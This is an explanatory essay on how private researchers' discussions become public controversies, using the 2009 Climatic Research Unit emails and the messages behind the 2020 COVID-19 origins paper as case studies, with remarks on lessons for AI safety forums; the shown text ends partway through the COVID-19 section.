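# How Private Discussion in Research Communities Becomes Public Controversy, and What AI Safety Communities Can Learn From It

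## What counts as private discussion, and how does it become public?

Researchers write far more than the papers, reports and testimony they make public. In emails, chat messages, comments on drafts and forum posts, they argue with colleagues, try out ideas they may drop the next day and admit to doubts. Most of this writing is read only by the people it was written for, but occasionally somebody steals it, leaks it, uses the law to obtain it or finds it in an old archive. Exposure occurs when discussion meant for colleagues reaches a wide audience its authors did not choose.

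The best-known case is the 2009 release of thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Later, private messages between the scientists behind an influential 2020 paper on the origin of COVID-19 also became public. People who work on AI safety, by contrast, have done much of their arguing on websites that anyone can read, so exposing them rarely requires stealing private messages.

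### Three kinds of talk

Private discussion has named recipients, so the writer knows everyone who will see the message, at least at first. Examples include an email to two co-authors, a direct message on Slack, the workplace chat service, and a small group on Signal, an encrypted messenger. Slack can keep a searchable archive under the employer's control, while Signal can delete messages after a set time. Any recipient can still take a screenshot, and a rash message is much harder to deny once a copy is circulating than a rash remark made aloud.

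In semi-private discussion, such as on members' mailing lists or in invitation-only chats, writers know what sort of people are reading but not who each reader is. Confidentiality depends on a rule or custom, and in a group of several hundred, a single member who dislikes the custom can make the discussion public.

Other discussions are open to the public but aimed at insiders. Anyone can read an open forum, and search engines index it, but its members write mainly for one another, using their own jargon and assuming familiarity with years of earlier argument. These discussions are not private, either legally or in fact, and a critic can reasonably say that people who publish on the web shouldn't complain when the public reads them. Members have a better complaint about how outsiders interpret what they write.

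The AI safety community, a loose network of people trying to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, has relied unusually heavily on open forums like these. Its members include hobbyists as well as people who work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Much of their early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI founded in 2009. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety work. Some research groups also talk on public servers on Discord, a chat service. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, professors may post under their own names alongside anonymous students, and readers vote posts up or down. Half-formed speculation can stay online for fifteen years on the same site as careful papers.

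### Routes of exposure

How a private discussion becomes public determines who chooses the timing and the extracts, and in a hack, the hacker chooses both. The climate writer Alice Bell recounts that in November 2009, intruders broke into RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. They began drafting a post that offered "a random selection of correspondence, code and documents" from the East Anglia server, but readers had no way to check whether the selection was random.

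An insider who leaks has the same freedom and also knows the context well, and often lets an intermediary make some of the choices. In Bell's contrasting case, documents reached the press through Greenpeace UK's investigations unit. They showed fossil-fuel and meat-producing countries lobbying the UN's climate panel to weaken its statements. The source, the campaigners and the newsrooms each helped decide what the public saw.

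In a freedom-of-information request, a legal demand that a public body release its records, the requester and the public body share control over what is released. The requester names the subject and period, and the body decides what it may lawfully withhold and, within limits, how long it takes. BuzzFeed News and The Washington Post used such requests to obtain emails of Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known infectious-disease official, which they published in 2021. Freedom-of-information laws do not directly cover private companies or most nonprofits, but a message from one of their staff to a professor at a state university may well count as the university's record.

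Lawsuits can expose the private records of private organisations. In legal discovery each side must hand over relevant documents, and in 2026 this process made private records from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, public after its co-founder Elon Musk sued it. Musk's lawyers questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a private journal. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes an entry from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Nobody had known of the journal until that January, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that people turned text messages between the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a former colleague into memes and parody songs. The opposing lawyers choose which documents to present, and the timing depends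 on the court's schedule. US evidence rules provide a safeguard that a leak lacks, because the other side can insist that the rest of a document be presented with the extract where fairness requires it.

A party to a lawsuit can also use a subpoena to demand private messages from people outside it. Nathan Calvin works for Encode, a nonprofit that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy arriving at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI for all his private communications on the bill. Calvin presented this as pressure on a critic. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, that Encode had taken Musk's side early on and that the company wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.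 Messages demanded this way become public only if someone hands them over and someone else files them in court or passes them on.

Old public posts can cause controversy without a breach. Anyone who searches the archive can choose which passage to circulate and when, even decades later. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to a futurists' mailing list in the 1990s, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. Apologising first gave him some control over the timing, which victims of a hack seldom have. Open posts also let any reader who doubts a quotation check its context, as long as the page stays up.

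### Front stage and backstage

People behave differently before an audience than among colleagues preparing for one. The standard sociological terms for this come from Erving Goffman. His book *The Presentation of Self* (1956) treated everyday conduct as a performance. The front region, or front stage, is where people perform, and backstage is where they contradict the impression they have fostered, in his words, "as a matter of course". Goffman borrowed an example from George Orwell, who watched a head waiter curse an apprentice at the kitchen door and then enter the dining room "graceful as a swan". Backstage language includes first names, swearing, griping and teasing. Mistakes made during work also stay backstage. For example, a customer who collects a repaired watch does not see how many mistakes the repairer made before getting it right.

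Goffman wrote that the facts that embarrass a performance are often no more real than the performance itself, so what people say in the kitchen is not necessarily truer than what they say in the dining room. People also perform for one another backstage. Team members want their colleagues to think them loyal, and they keep up morale by telling each other that the show will go well. A leaked boast or a sneer at an opponent is therefore weak evidence of what its author privately believed, because it may have been a performance for colleagues.

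He also observed that a discreditable disclosure about one part of a person's life casts doubt on other parts where there was nothing to hide, which is why a few bad sentences can damage a whole body of research. He noted too that a region is front or back only in relation to a particular performance. A LessWrong thread is backstage relative to testimony before a legislature, but it is also a stage for the member who posts there, because peers vote on what they write.

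*Science on Stage* (Hilgartner, 2000) applies this analysis to expert advice. It compares three reports on diet and health from the US National Academy of Sciences. One was very influential, one lost its credibility, and the Academy cancelled the third before it appeared. The Academy's committees deliberate in confidence and then typically speak with a single voice. The confidentiality hides disagreements that outsiders could use to build a rival account. In a short summary of the book, *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000), Hilgartner adds that the Academy also publishes official descriptions of its backstage, which present it as a place where disinterested people follow impersonal procedures. These descriptions seem to make a leak more damaging, since any quarrel that gets out contradicts both the Academy's account of the science and its account of how the experts reached their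 conclusions.

In *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building*, Benowitz reported on a legal dispute that threatened to force the Academy's committees to work under public scrutiny. Hilgartner doubted that opening meetings would help, because participants may move the sensitive conversation somewhere else once observers are let in. In his view, there is always some backstage, and institutions can only choose who controls access to it.

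Online, little separates the regions. Goffman had already described this problem in broadcasting, where an announcer might hold his nose just off camera while showing the sponsor's product, and a turn of the camera could ruin him. In *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately* (2011), Marwick and boyd interviewed Twitter users about a similar problem, called context collapse. They found that social media "collapse multiple audiences into single contexts", so that a person can no longer talk one way to friends and another way to an employer. In a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, they add that privacy settings do not solve the problem, because even a restricted account brings together groups that would not normally meet. Their subjects knew they were writing on Twitter, but a researcher whose emails become public, or whose ten-year-old post recirculates,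 faces context collapse only after writing. The new readers lack the background the author took for granted, and the author can no longer rewrite the message for them.

### How scientists talk about their own work

The best evidence on why sound research can look bad behind the scenes comes from *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), a study by the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay of biochemists who disagreed about how cells make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy. In the chapter *Contexts of scientific discourse*, Gilbert and Mulkay compare two published papers with interviews with a leading author of each, whom they call Leman and Spender.

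Leman's paper opens with a long-held "assumption" about where the energy goes. It then cites recent results from several laboratories as suggesting a different model, and proposes a critical test. In the interview, however, Leman said that the head of his former laboratory had come running into a seminar, pulled him out and explained an idea in about thirty seconds. "Oh my God, this must be right!" Leman remembered feeling. The experiments came afterwards, and they produced the results that the paper cites as having suggested the model. The "several laboratories" seem to have been two at most, one of them his former laboratory. He had wanted the critical test to provide "some nice good thermodynamic data" to support the case.

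Spender's paper presents an earlier measurement as sound and offers a second way of confirming it. Asked whether there were people who doubted the earlier figures, he told the interviewers, "You bet there were," and said some had denied that the effect existed at all. His methods section lists mannitol as the chemical in which his team suspended the cell parts they were studying. They used it because somebody in Japan had done so ten years before and they saw no good reason to change.

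Gilbert and Mulkay call these two ways of speaking repertoires. In the empiricist repertoire, which dominates papers, conclusions follow from the evidence and any competent person would have reached them. In the contingent repertoire, which scientists also use when they talk informally, what they did and believed also depended on flashes of insight, earlier commitments, personality, craft skill and friendships, and could have been different. Spender said that a scientist who thinks a rival is a "dum-dum" writes that the rival "overlooked" something. He added, "We still know what's going on. We just don't make it public."

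The following chapter, *Accounting for error*, describes how scientists use the second repertoire when they disagree. They credit their own views to the facts and attribute their rivals' mistakes to dogmatism, strong personalities or careers built on the wrong theory. One interviewee said that an opponent "always had a hearing problem" when asked a question at meetings. Outsiders reason the same way when they read exposed messages and conclude that ambition or friendship, rather than evidence, produced the findings. This reasoning is poor because the same personal factors also lie behind correct results, so we can't judge from Leman's thirty seconds whether the model was right.

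It is unclear how widely this finding applies, because the close comparison covers only two scientists, and Gilbert and Mulkay themselves asked for evidence from other fields. Interviews also differ from emails, although they found the same two repertoires in conference discussions and in scientists' jokes. The climate emails offered something like a natural test. Marianne Ryghaug and Tomas Moe Skjølsvold analysed the affair and concluded that climate science looks like any other science. Reporting their conclusion on RealClimate in *The obvious answer*, rasmus (2011) remarked that this was no news to researchers. The trouble was that many other people did not know it. Raman and Pearce (2020), in *Learning the lessons of Climategate*, argue that an idealised picture of science turned the emails into a scandal. But normal conduct can still be at fault, and they also report that an official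 review cleared the scientists of dishonesty but found a consistent failure to be properly open.

### What exposure can reveal

Exposed messages may therefore contain different kinds of material, sometimes in the same thread, and much of the dispute after an exposure is about which kind people are reading.

Private messages may reveal wrongdoing, meaning that somebody broke, or planned to break, a law, a professional rule or a duty to the public. Whether they do depends on what the person did or planned and what the rule says. The tone of the message hardly matters, since someone can arrange the destruction of records in a polite email.

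Private messages that become public may reveal ordinary informality, such as the swearing, rivalry and shop talk that Goffman, and Gilbert and Mulkay, would lead us to expect in any office or laboratory. One way to check is to compare them with the private messages of a similar group working on an uncontroversial subject. If the two would look much the same, the finding is about people at work in general rather than this group in particular.

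Or they may reveal a private-public gap, a difference between what researchers tell each other and what they tell the public on the same question. Spender's silence about his critics is a small example. His fellow specialists could infer what he left out, so perhaps it misled few of them. The same silence in advice to a government would be more serious, because officials could not infer what was missing. A reader needs both statements and their dates to establish a gap, because a researcher may have changed their mind between the two.

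Finally, exposure may reveal an idea that sounds monstrous or mad to outsiders, whether or not anyone meant to act on it. Military analysts have had to think about losing wars. Members of AI safety forums have debated the pivotal act, a single drastic action that would durably prevent an AI catastrophe. It matters whether the author was describing such an option, recommending it or preparing to carry it out, and a one-sentence quotation often leaves that out.

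## What did the 2009 climate emails show?

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia had only three full-time academic staff in 2009, yet it kept one of the most widely used records of global temperature and did well-known work on the climate of the past thousand years. Its director, Phil Jones, and his colleague Keith Briffa also helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. When someone put their emails online that November, critics treated them as evidence against the whole field.

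The Associated Press was still describing the affair harshly three years later. *UK police close 'Climategate' investigation* (Satter, 2012) said the stolen emails showed researchers discussing how to dodge information requests, keep opponents' work out of journals and destroy data. Each charge has some basis, though not an equally strong one. Official inquiries found no fraud in the unit's science, but one of them judged a 1999 graph misleading, and the university broke the rules on public access to information.

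### The release and the police inquiry

RealClimate's *The CRU hack* (2009) reports that someone broke into the blog on 17 November 2009 and that its editors warned the university the same day. That evening, an anonymous comment on The Air Vent, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science, announced the release and called the subject "too important to be kept under wraps". Newspapers were covering the story by 20 November. Less than three weeks later, governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a new climate agreement.

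The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) puts the released material at 160 megabytes, with more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) counts 1,073 main emails from 166 authors, dating from March 1996 to November 2009. Jones wrote 174, Briffa wrote 117, and Michael Mann, the American scientist behind the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, wrote 140.

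The released material made up less than 0.3 per cent of the files on the unit's back-up server. Russell's team presumed that somebody had picked the emails to support a point of view. They tried to examine the rest, but the volume of material and the continuing police investigation largely prevented this. A selection like this can leave out an innocent explanation, but Jones did not deny writing the messages that caused him the most trouble.

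Norfolk police closed their investigation into the theft of the emails in July 2012 without naming a culprit. BBC's *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry* (2012) reports that the attackers broke several passwords to reach the server, that the police called the theft "sophisticated and orchestrated", and that a three-year limit on prosecution was about to run out. Climate Audit's *Norfolk Police Inquiry at East Anglia Ends* (2012) reproduces the police statement, which said there was no evidence that anyone at the university took part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police close the investigation into ClimateGate* reports that there was also no evidence of a hostile state's involvement. A second batch of emails had appeared in late 2011.

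### "Hide the decline"

The most famous sentence in the archive concerns tree rings. Good thermometer coverage goes back only to about 1850, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from indirect evidence, called proxies, such as tree rings. In cold places, a warm summer tends to leave a wider or denser ring. Researchers drill cores from many trees, measure the width and density of each ring, and combine the measurements from a region into a single series. They compare that series with thermometer readings from the years when both exist, derive a statistical formula for converting ring measurements into temperatures, and apply it to the older rings. Combining many regions gives an estimate for a whole hemisphere, with far wider margins of error than modern readings.

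The method assumes that trees responded to temperature in earlier centuries as they did in the years used for the comparison. This assumption fails in one of Briffa's series, based on ring density at northern sites. Jones told the House of Commons committee that the rings matched temperature very well from the late nineteenth century until 1960, after which measured temperatures rose more than the rings indicated. Specialists call this the divergence problem. It affects only some tree-ring series, and in 2010 Russell and colleagues reported that nobody fully understood the cause. Briffa had described it in the journal *Nature* in 1998.

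On 16 November 1999 Jones was preparing a graph of the last thousand years for the cover of the World Meteorological Organization's annual statement on the climate. He told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps to each series" from 1981 onwards, and "from 1961 for Keith's to hide the decline". Mike is Mann, who had published a reconstruction in *Nature*, and Keith is Briffa. The "real temps" are thermometer readings. The decline is the fall in Briffa's tree-ring curve after 1960, which was awkward because thermometers showed the world warming. A newcomer would naturally misread it as a fall in the world's temperature.

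The word "trick" mattered less than the headlines suggested. Scientists often use it to mean a neat way of handling a problem, as RealClimate explained. Lord Lawson, who chaired the sceptical Global Warming Policy Foundation, accepted that reading when he appeared before the committee.

Jones's handling of the data is harder to dismiss. RealClimate described Mann's trick as plotting the thermometer record along with the reconstruction. Jones went further in his graph for the World Meteorological Organization by joining the thermometer readings onto the proxy series. He joined them to Briffa's series at the point where the tree-ring data began to diverge from the thermometer readings. Steve McIntyre, who checks climate scientists' statistics on his blog, Climate Audit, told the Russell review that the IPCC's version of the trick was "merely the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960", not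 a clever method.

Jones had a respectable reason to cut the series. If the aim is to show the most likely course of past temperature, it makes sense to drop readings known to be wrong, and Briffa's group had itself advised against using that part of the series. But if tree rings failed to reflect a warming we can measure, they might also have failed to reflect one in the Middle Ages, and a reader who never sees the bad stretch cannot know to ask about it. Lawson made much the same point to the MPs. I don't think these positions conflict, because a scientist can leave bad readings out of a best estimate and still tell readers about them.

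Russell and colleagues took roughly this view. They held that cutting a series short or splicing two kinds of data need not mislead anyone, but that the 1999 graph was misleading because it disclosed neither. Its caption listed tree rings, corals, ice cores and "historical and long instrumental records", but nothing in it showed that one kind of data replaced another partway along a line. The Independent reported that Geoffrey Boulton, a member of the review team, said Jones had not meant to mislead, because the document explained the true position elsewhere. That fits poorly with the review's complaint that the caption or text should have made the procedures clear.

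The MPs were more lenient. They decided that "hide the decline" was shorthand for "discarding data known to be erroneous", and that Jones could not have been concealing something on which he had published papers. This is a good reply to the charge of conspiracy, but someone looking at the cover of a meteorological report was unlikely to have read a technical paper on tree growth. There was a modest private-public gap between specialists and everybody else.

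It is unclear how much the graph mattered. It only illustrated a short annual document, but a similar figure in the IPCC's 2001 report became famous. By 2007 the IPCC was discussing the divergence in its text and showing the uncertainty in its reconstructions, and the review found nothing misleading in that version.

### Keeping papers out

In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann that he and Kevin Trenberth would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Jones and Trenberth were leading a chapter of the report together. One of the papers, by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, argued that economic growth around weather stations explained much of the warming recorded on land. They estimated that removing this effect would cut the trend from 0.27 degrees per decade to 0.11 or less.

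The first two drafts of the chapter left the paper out, and a reviewer objected. The report published in 2007 cited the paper but rejected it in a paragraph, on the grounds that the link between warming and development was no longer statistically significant after accounting for changes in atmospheric circulation. McKitrick called this claim an invention because nobody had produced a test to support it.

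Jones told the Russell team that he had written the email on the spur of the moment and that the paper was wrong. Correcting the land record as the paper proposed would have put it at odds with ocean and satellite measurements. Brian Hoskins, one of the editors who oversaw the chapter, said that the whole writing team made such decisions, not Jones alone. The Russell team found no improper exclusion. It said the writers might have rejected the paper too easily, but called this speculation.

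So the email is good evidence that Jones wanted to keep the paper out, but not that he had the power to. Critics can still fairly object that a lead author who had made up his mind before the first draft was hardly an impartial judge of the paper, whatever its merits. The chapter's first two drafts did leave the paper out, as he had said he would.

Other emails about journals read differently once more of the correspondence came out. In June 2003 Briffa, then an editor of *The Holocene*, asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a manuscript, which on its own looks like an attempt to rig the decision. The surrounding messages, which Briffa gave to the inquiry, show that he had held one strongly critical report for ten months and was chasing a second that was badly late. When the second report arrived, it was lukewarm, and he apologised to the authors for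 the delay and offered them a fast route to publication if they could meet the criticisms.

The case of the journal *Climate Research* is less clear. In 2003 it published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas which denied that recent warmth was unusual. Jones told Mann that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of "this troublesome editor". None of the paper's four reviewers had recommended rejection, but the publisher later admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions, and several editors resigned over the paper. Russell's team asked the editor of *The Lancet*, Richard Horton, how peer review works in medicine, and concluded that fights like this are common in contested fields. That supports calling Jones's conduct ordinary, but the review spent little time on whether threatening to boycott a journal ought to be ordinary.

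### Deleted emails and refused requests

The critics' case is strongest on public records. Britain's general right of access to information took effect in January 2005. A month later, Jones wrote to Mann about a file of weather-station data, saying that if two of his critics ever heard about the new law, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". The university later assured MPs that nobody had destroyed any of the adjusted station data, so Satter's phrase about destroying data fits Jones's talk better than anything the unit is known to have done.

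Some of the obstruction was merely tiresome. In January 2007 the university logged a request for the list of stations behind the unit's temperature record. It replied that the raw data were available from public databases, without saying which stations the unit had used. In April the requester wrote, "I don't understand why this is so hard." The list of 4,138 stations was released in October. Scientists are supposed to check each other's work by looking for errors, but Jones had refused data to an earlier inquirer on the ground that "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it".

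The events of May 2008 were more serious. David Holland, a critic of the IPCC, had asked for the correspondence of Briffa and his colleague Tim Osborn about their chapter of the 2007 report. Holland set out the order of events in evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. On 9 May Jones forwarded the request to colleagues with the comment "We think we've found a way around this." On 29 May he asked Mann to delete any emails exchanged with Briffa about the report. He said Briffa would do the same, and asked Mann to pass the message on to another scientist, Eugene Wahl. The email's subject line was "IPCC & FOI", as a reader pointed out on RealClimate the day the story broke.

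Briffa had sent Wahl the IPCC reviewers' comments in confidence and asked him whether the draft was fair, although Wahl's own paper was part of the dispute. Briffa explained at the time that he worried about his own objectivity, and the chapter's leaders knew he was contacting Wahl. John Mitchell, one of the chapter's review editors, still found the message "problematic". He said it looked like an honest request for advice, but its heavy emphasis on secrecy suggested that Briffa may have sensed it was improper.

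Russell and colleagues saw "clear incitement to delete e-mails" but no evidence of an attempt to delete anything that someone had already requested. I find the second finding hard to reconcile with the dates. Jones had Holland's request by 9 May, and the emails he wanted deleted three weeks later were about the same chapter. The dates don't show whether the recipients did as he asked. The reviewers thought it likely that many of the deleted messages survived on the back-up server and that the hackers then published them.

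Defenders of the unit say that its critics were harassing it, and there is evidence for this. In five days in July 2009 the university logged some 60 requests, most of them about confidentiality agreements. One applicant sent in a template with the instruction to insert "5 or so countries" still in place. The unit's three academics might well have felt besieged. But Lawson pointed out to MPs that the evasion came first, and the log supports this. The university recorded only four such requests in 2007 and two in 2008, and Jones asked Mann to delete emails fourteen months before the July 2009 requests.

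Section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act makes it an offence to destroy or conceal a record in order to keep it from someone entitled to see it. But prosecutors had to bring a case within six months of the offence, and the emails surfaced a year and a half after Jones wrote to Mann. In January 2010 the deputy information commissioner, Graham Smith, said that the chance of a prosecution was "long gone", and that the university had not handled Holland's requests as the Act required.

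The university protested that nobody had investigated. The commissioner's office agreed that it had issued no formal decision, but repeated that the elements of an offence might be present. The MPs saw *prima facie* evidence of a breach, criticised the office for saying more than it could substantiate, and asked the government to review the time limit. No court ever considered whether the scientists had committed an offence. On the civil question, the commissioner's office found in July 2010 that the unit had broken the information rules twice over one of Holland's requests, first by ignoring it and then by refusing the data, as The Register's *Info commissioner finds saintly CRU crew guilty* (2010) reported.

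### The inquiries and their critics

Three British inquiries reported between March and July 2010, each with a narrow remit. The House of Commons committee looked at access to data and the alleged misconduct. With an election coming, it took oral evidence on one day. It found no systematic attempt to mislead and no subversion of peer review. It blamed the university more than Jones for the culture of refusing requests.

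The university set up the other two inquiries. Lord Oxburgh, a former rector of Imperial College London, led a panel on the quality of the science, which examined 11 of the unit's papers and interviewed its staff. It saw "no evidence of any deliberate scientific malpractice", according to Times Higher Education's *Review finds no 'malpractice' by UEA climate scientists*, though it thought the researchers could have used better statistics. It also complained that popular accounts of their work had glossed over too many caveats. Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, led the third inquiry, which examined the scientists' conduct. It cleared them of dishonesty but found that they had not been open enough. Jones, who had stepped aside as director, returned to a comparable post at the unit.

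Mann's employer, Pennsylvania State University, held two reviews, and neither found misconduct, according to the blog Scholars and Rogues (2010). In 2011 the US Commerce Department's inspector general reported no evidence that government climate scientists had manipulated temperature data. The National Science Foundation's inspector general closed an investigation of Mann the same year without finding misconduct.

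Critics called the British inquiries a whitewash. Patrick Michaels of the Cato Institute objected that the university had commissioned and paid for the Russell review, according to the institute's account of his newspaper article. Michaels was not neutral, since he had co-written the paper that Jones wanted to keep out of the IPCC report, but his point about the university's role is not disputed. Andrew Montford made the most detailed attack in *Climategate Inquiries*, written for Lawson's foundation. He argued that all three inquiries were hurried and vague about their terms, and that the Royal Society had let the unit suggest which papers Oxburgh's panel should read. The Register (2011) added that the panel's report was only five pages long, and that Oxburgh invested in renewable energy and had not declared all his interests in Parliament.

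There were also gaps between the inquiries' remits. The MPs expected Oxburgh's panel to deal with the discarded tree-ring data, while Russell's team declined to give an opinion on whether the unit's science was valid. Russell's team interviewed members of the unit, other university staff and two IPCC editors, but the critics could only make written submissions. The team reasoned that fairness required a hearing for the people it might criticise, and that the critics were not among them. That may be right, but someone like McIntyre could have told the team which follow-up questions to ask.

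These objections seriously weaken the Oxburgh report. A five-page report on 11 papers, chosen with help from the people under examination, cannot establish much. The objections weaken the Russell report less, because it published most of its evidence and criticised the university that was paying for it. Even so, several inquiries of limited scope found no fraud, but they did not prove there was none.

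Judith Curry, a climate scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a criticism that doesn't depend on fraud. In *Can scientists rebuild the public trust in climate science?* (2010), she argued that her colleagues kept blaming a "denial machine" funded by oil companies, when most of the people asking for data were now technically trained amateurs who worked unpaid and wanted to audit the results. The auditors worried about unconscious bias, which medical researchers use double-blind trials to guard against, because the same scientists built the temperature record, did research with it and used it to test climate models. Curry thought the scientists had compromised core research values in a "misguided war against the skeptics", and then responded to the scandal by pointing to their own expertise, which was no longer enough to make people trust them.

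### Checking the science without the emails

The best evidence against the charge of faked warming came from separate analyses of thermometer readings. Russell and colleagues downloaded station data from two public American archives and wrote their own program in less than two days. They plotted global averages from adjusted and unadjusted readings, and all the curves closely matched the unit's. NASA and the US National Climatic Data Center had already reached similar results using their own choices of stations and corrections. In 2011 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, partly funded by a climate-sceptic organisation, produced another record. The BBC reported that it confirmed the broad accuracy of the unit's record.

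This answers only part of Curry's complaint. People could check whether the thermometers showed warming without anything from the unit, but to reproduce its record exactly they needed its list of stations, which the unit had made hard to get. Russell's team also said it had not tested whether the stations themselves gave a true picture, for instance where cities had grown up around them. Several analyses that start from overlapping readings can share any fault in those readings.

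The reply is weaker for the past thousand years. The IPCC's 2007 report plotted 12 reconstructions, and the reviewers knew of no published one left out that would have shown a very different picture. But the 12 were not fully independent, because at least four of them used the same series of Briffa's, from the Yamal peninsula in Siberia. The IPCC said that the late twentieth century was "likely" the warmest half-century in at least 1,300 years, by which it meant a probability above two in three. In a February 2006 email that was also in the stolen archive, Briffa had warned a fellow author not to go further than that, because "the real independence of the inputs to most subsequent analyses is minimal".

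## What did the messages behind the COVID-19 origins paper show?

On 17 March 2020 five scientists published a short paper in *Nature Medicine* arguing that the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved naturally. They were Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research in California, Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney and Robert Garry of Tulane University in New Orleans. They wrote in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020) that the virus "is not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus", and added, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible."

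Six weeks before the paper was published, Andersen told his co-authors that an accidental escape from a laboratory was "highly likely". Within three weeks of publication, he had begun to doubt one of the paper's arguments. The gap between private and public statements is wider here than any in the climate emails. But the same messages suggest that Andersen and his co-authors privately favoured a natural origin when the paper appeared.

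### Who released the messages

Information requests and lawsuits began to force the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to release emails in 2021, according to The Nation. The authors' Slack messages came out later. In 2023, when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, its Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic collected more than 8,000 pages from the paper's American contributors. The subcommittee's majority staff published a report, *The Proximal Origin of a Cover-Up* (2023), on 11 July, the day Andersen and Garry testified.

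The staff had cropped images of the messages to show the passages they wanted. But Microsoft Word keeps the hidden part of a cropped picture, and those parts remained in the published PDF. The Intercept's *House Republicans Accidentally Released a Trove of Damning Covid Documents* (2023) explains how its reporters followed a Twitter user's lead and recovered the full pages.

The latest releases came from Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. His office's online index (2026) lists Slack messages released on 21 July 2026, followed by diaries and emails of Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious-disease institute in 2020. Fauci refused to answer questions at a hearing on 29 July, and the committee voted to hold him in contempt. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* (2026), Paul said Fauci had privately known of "a mountain of evidence"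 for a laboratory origin.

The Slack files are again a selection. In the first batch from Senator Rand Paul's office, the stamped page numbers jump from 249 to 283 and from 287 to 1,213. The first extract is a single page, but the other two are five and seven pages, long enough to show the replies.

### The furin site and the pangolins

A coronavirus enters cells using its spike protein. One part of the spike, the receptor-binding domain, attaches to a protein called ACE2 on the surface of human cells. The spike works better if an enzyme cuts it at the boundary between its two halves. *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals the Progression of COVID-19* describes 12 extra genetic letters that SARS-CoV-2 has at that boundary. They create a furin cleavage site, where furin, a common human enzyme, can cut the spike.

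Two features of the new virus looked odd in January 2020. Its receptor-binding domain seemed to bind to human cells very well, yet it differed from that of the closest known relative, RaTG13, a bat virus that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced. The new virus also had a furin site, which more distant coronaviruses such as MERS have but nobody had seen in the group that includes SARS. And the outbreak had begun in Wuhan, where the institute collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them.

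People use "lab leak" for three different events. Someone could have engineered the virus, for instance by inserting the furin site. Someone could have grown a natural virus through many rounds in cells or animals until it adapted, a technique called serial passage. Or a researcher could have caught an unaltered bat virus while handling samples. Comparing genomes can provide evidence about engineering and some about serial passage, but little about an infected researcher, because the virus would look the same if it had infected a market trader instead.

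Early in February 2020, the authors saw sequences of coronaviruses from pangolins, scaly anteaters smuggled into China. One matched SARS-CoV-2 at all six key positions in the receptor-binding domain. *Coronavirus, the King Who Wanted More Than a Crown* gives the similarity as 97.4 per cent for the domain but only 85 to 92 per cent for the whole genome. So the binding domain could arise naturally, but the pangolin viruses were too distant from SARS-CoV-2 to be its ancestor and had no furin site.

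On 24 February Holmes shared a bat virus called RmYN02, which had an insertion at the same place as the furin site. This made it easier to believe that the furin site had been inserted naturally, though furin could not cut the insertion in RmYN02.

The authors therefore had a good reason to become more doubtful that the virus was engineered. They had a weaker reason to drop the serial passage hypothesis, and these sequences gave them no reason to dismiss the possibility that a researcher had been infected.

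### From the conference call to the paper

On 31 January Andersen wrote to Fauci that he and three colleagues found the genome "inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory". He later told House investigators that this was "a bit of a fancy way" of saying the virus might be engineered. According to Andersen, Fauci told him by phone that if he thought the virus came from a laboratory, he should write a peer-reviewed paper about it.

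Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, organised a conference call for 1 February. Fauci and the NIH director, Francis Collins, joined. Andersen set out his concerns. Two European virologists, Ron Fouchier and Christian Drosten, objected that nobody would choose an unknown virus as the starting point for such an experiment. The paper's first draft existed by 7.40 that evening.

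Andersen remained unconvinced. He named the authors' Slack channel "Project Wuhan Engineering" and wrote there that a lab escape was "so friggin' likely to have happened" because the Wuhan laboratory was already doing this kind of work. On 2 February he called accidental escape "highly likely" and "not some fringe theory", but accepted that nobody could prove it either way.

Two days later Andersen was advising the US National Academies on a document for the White House. He told them that engineering with intent was "demonstrably not the case" and urged them to deny it in plain language. He explained that he liked the phrase "consistent with" natural evolution for scientists but thought it too weak for everybody else. In its *Visual timeline*, U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group highly critical of the authors, sets this advice beside a message from the following day, in which Andersen told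 his co-authors that he leaned towards the virus having developed in cell culture. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since growing a virus in cells is not the same as engineering it. But readers of the advice would not have guessed that he suspected a laboratory origin.

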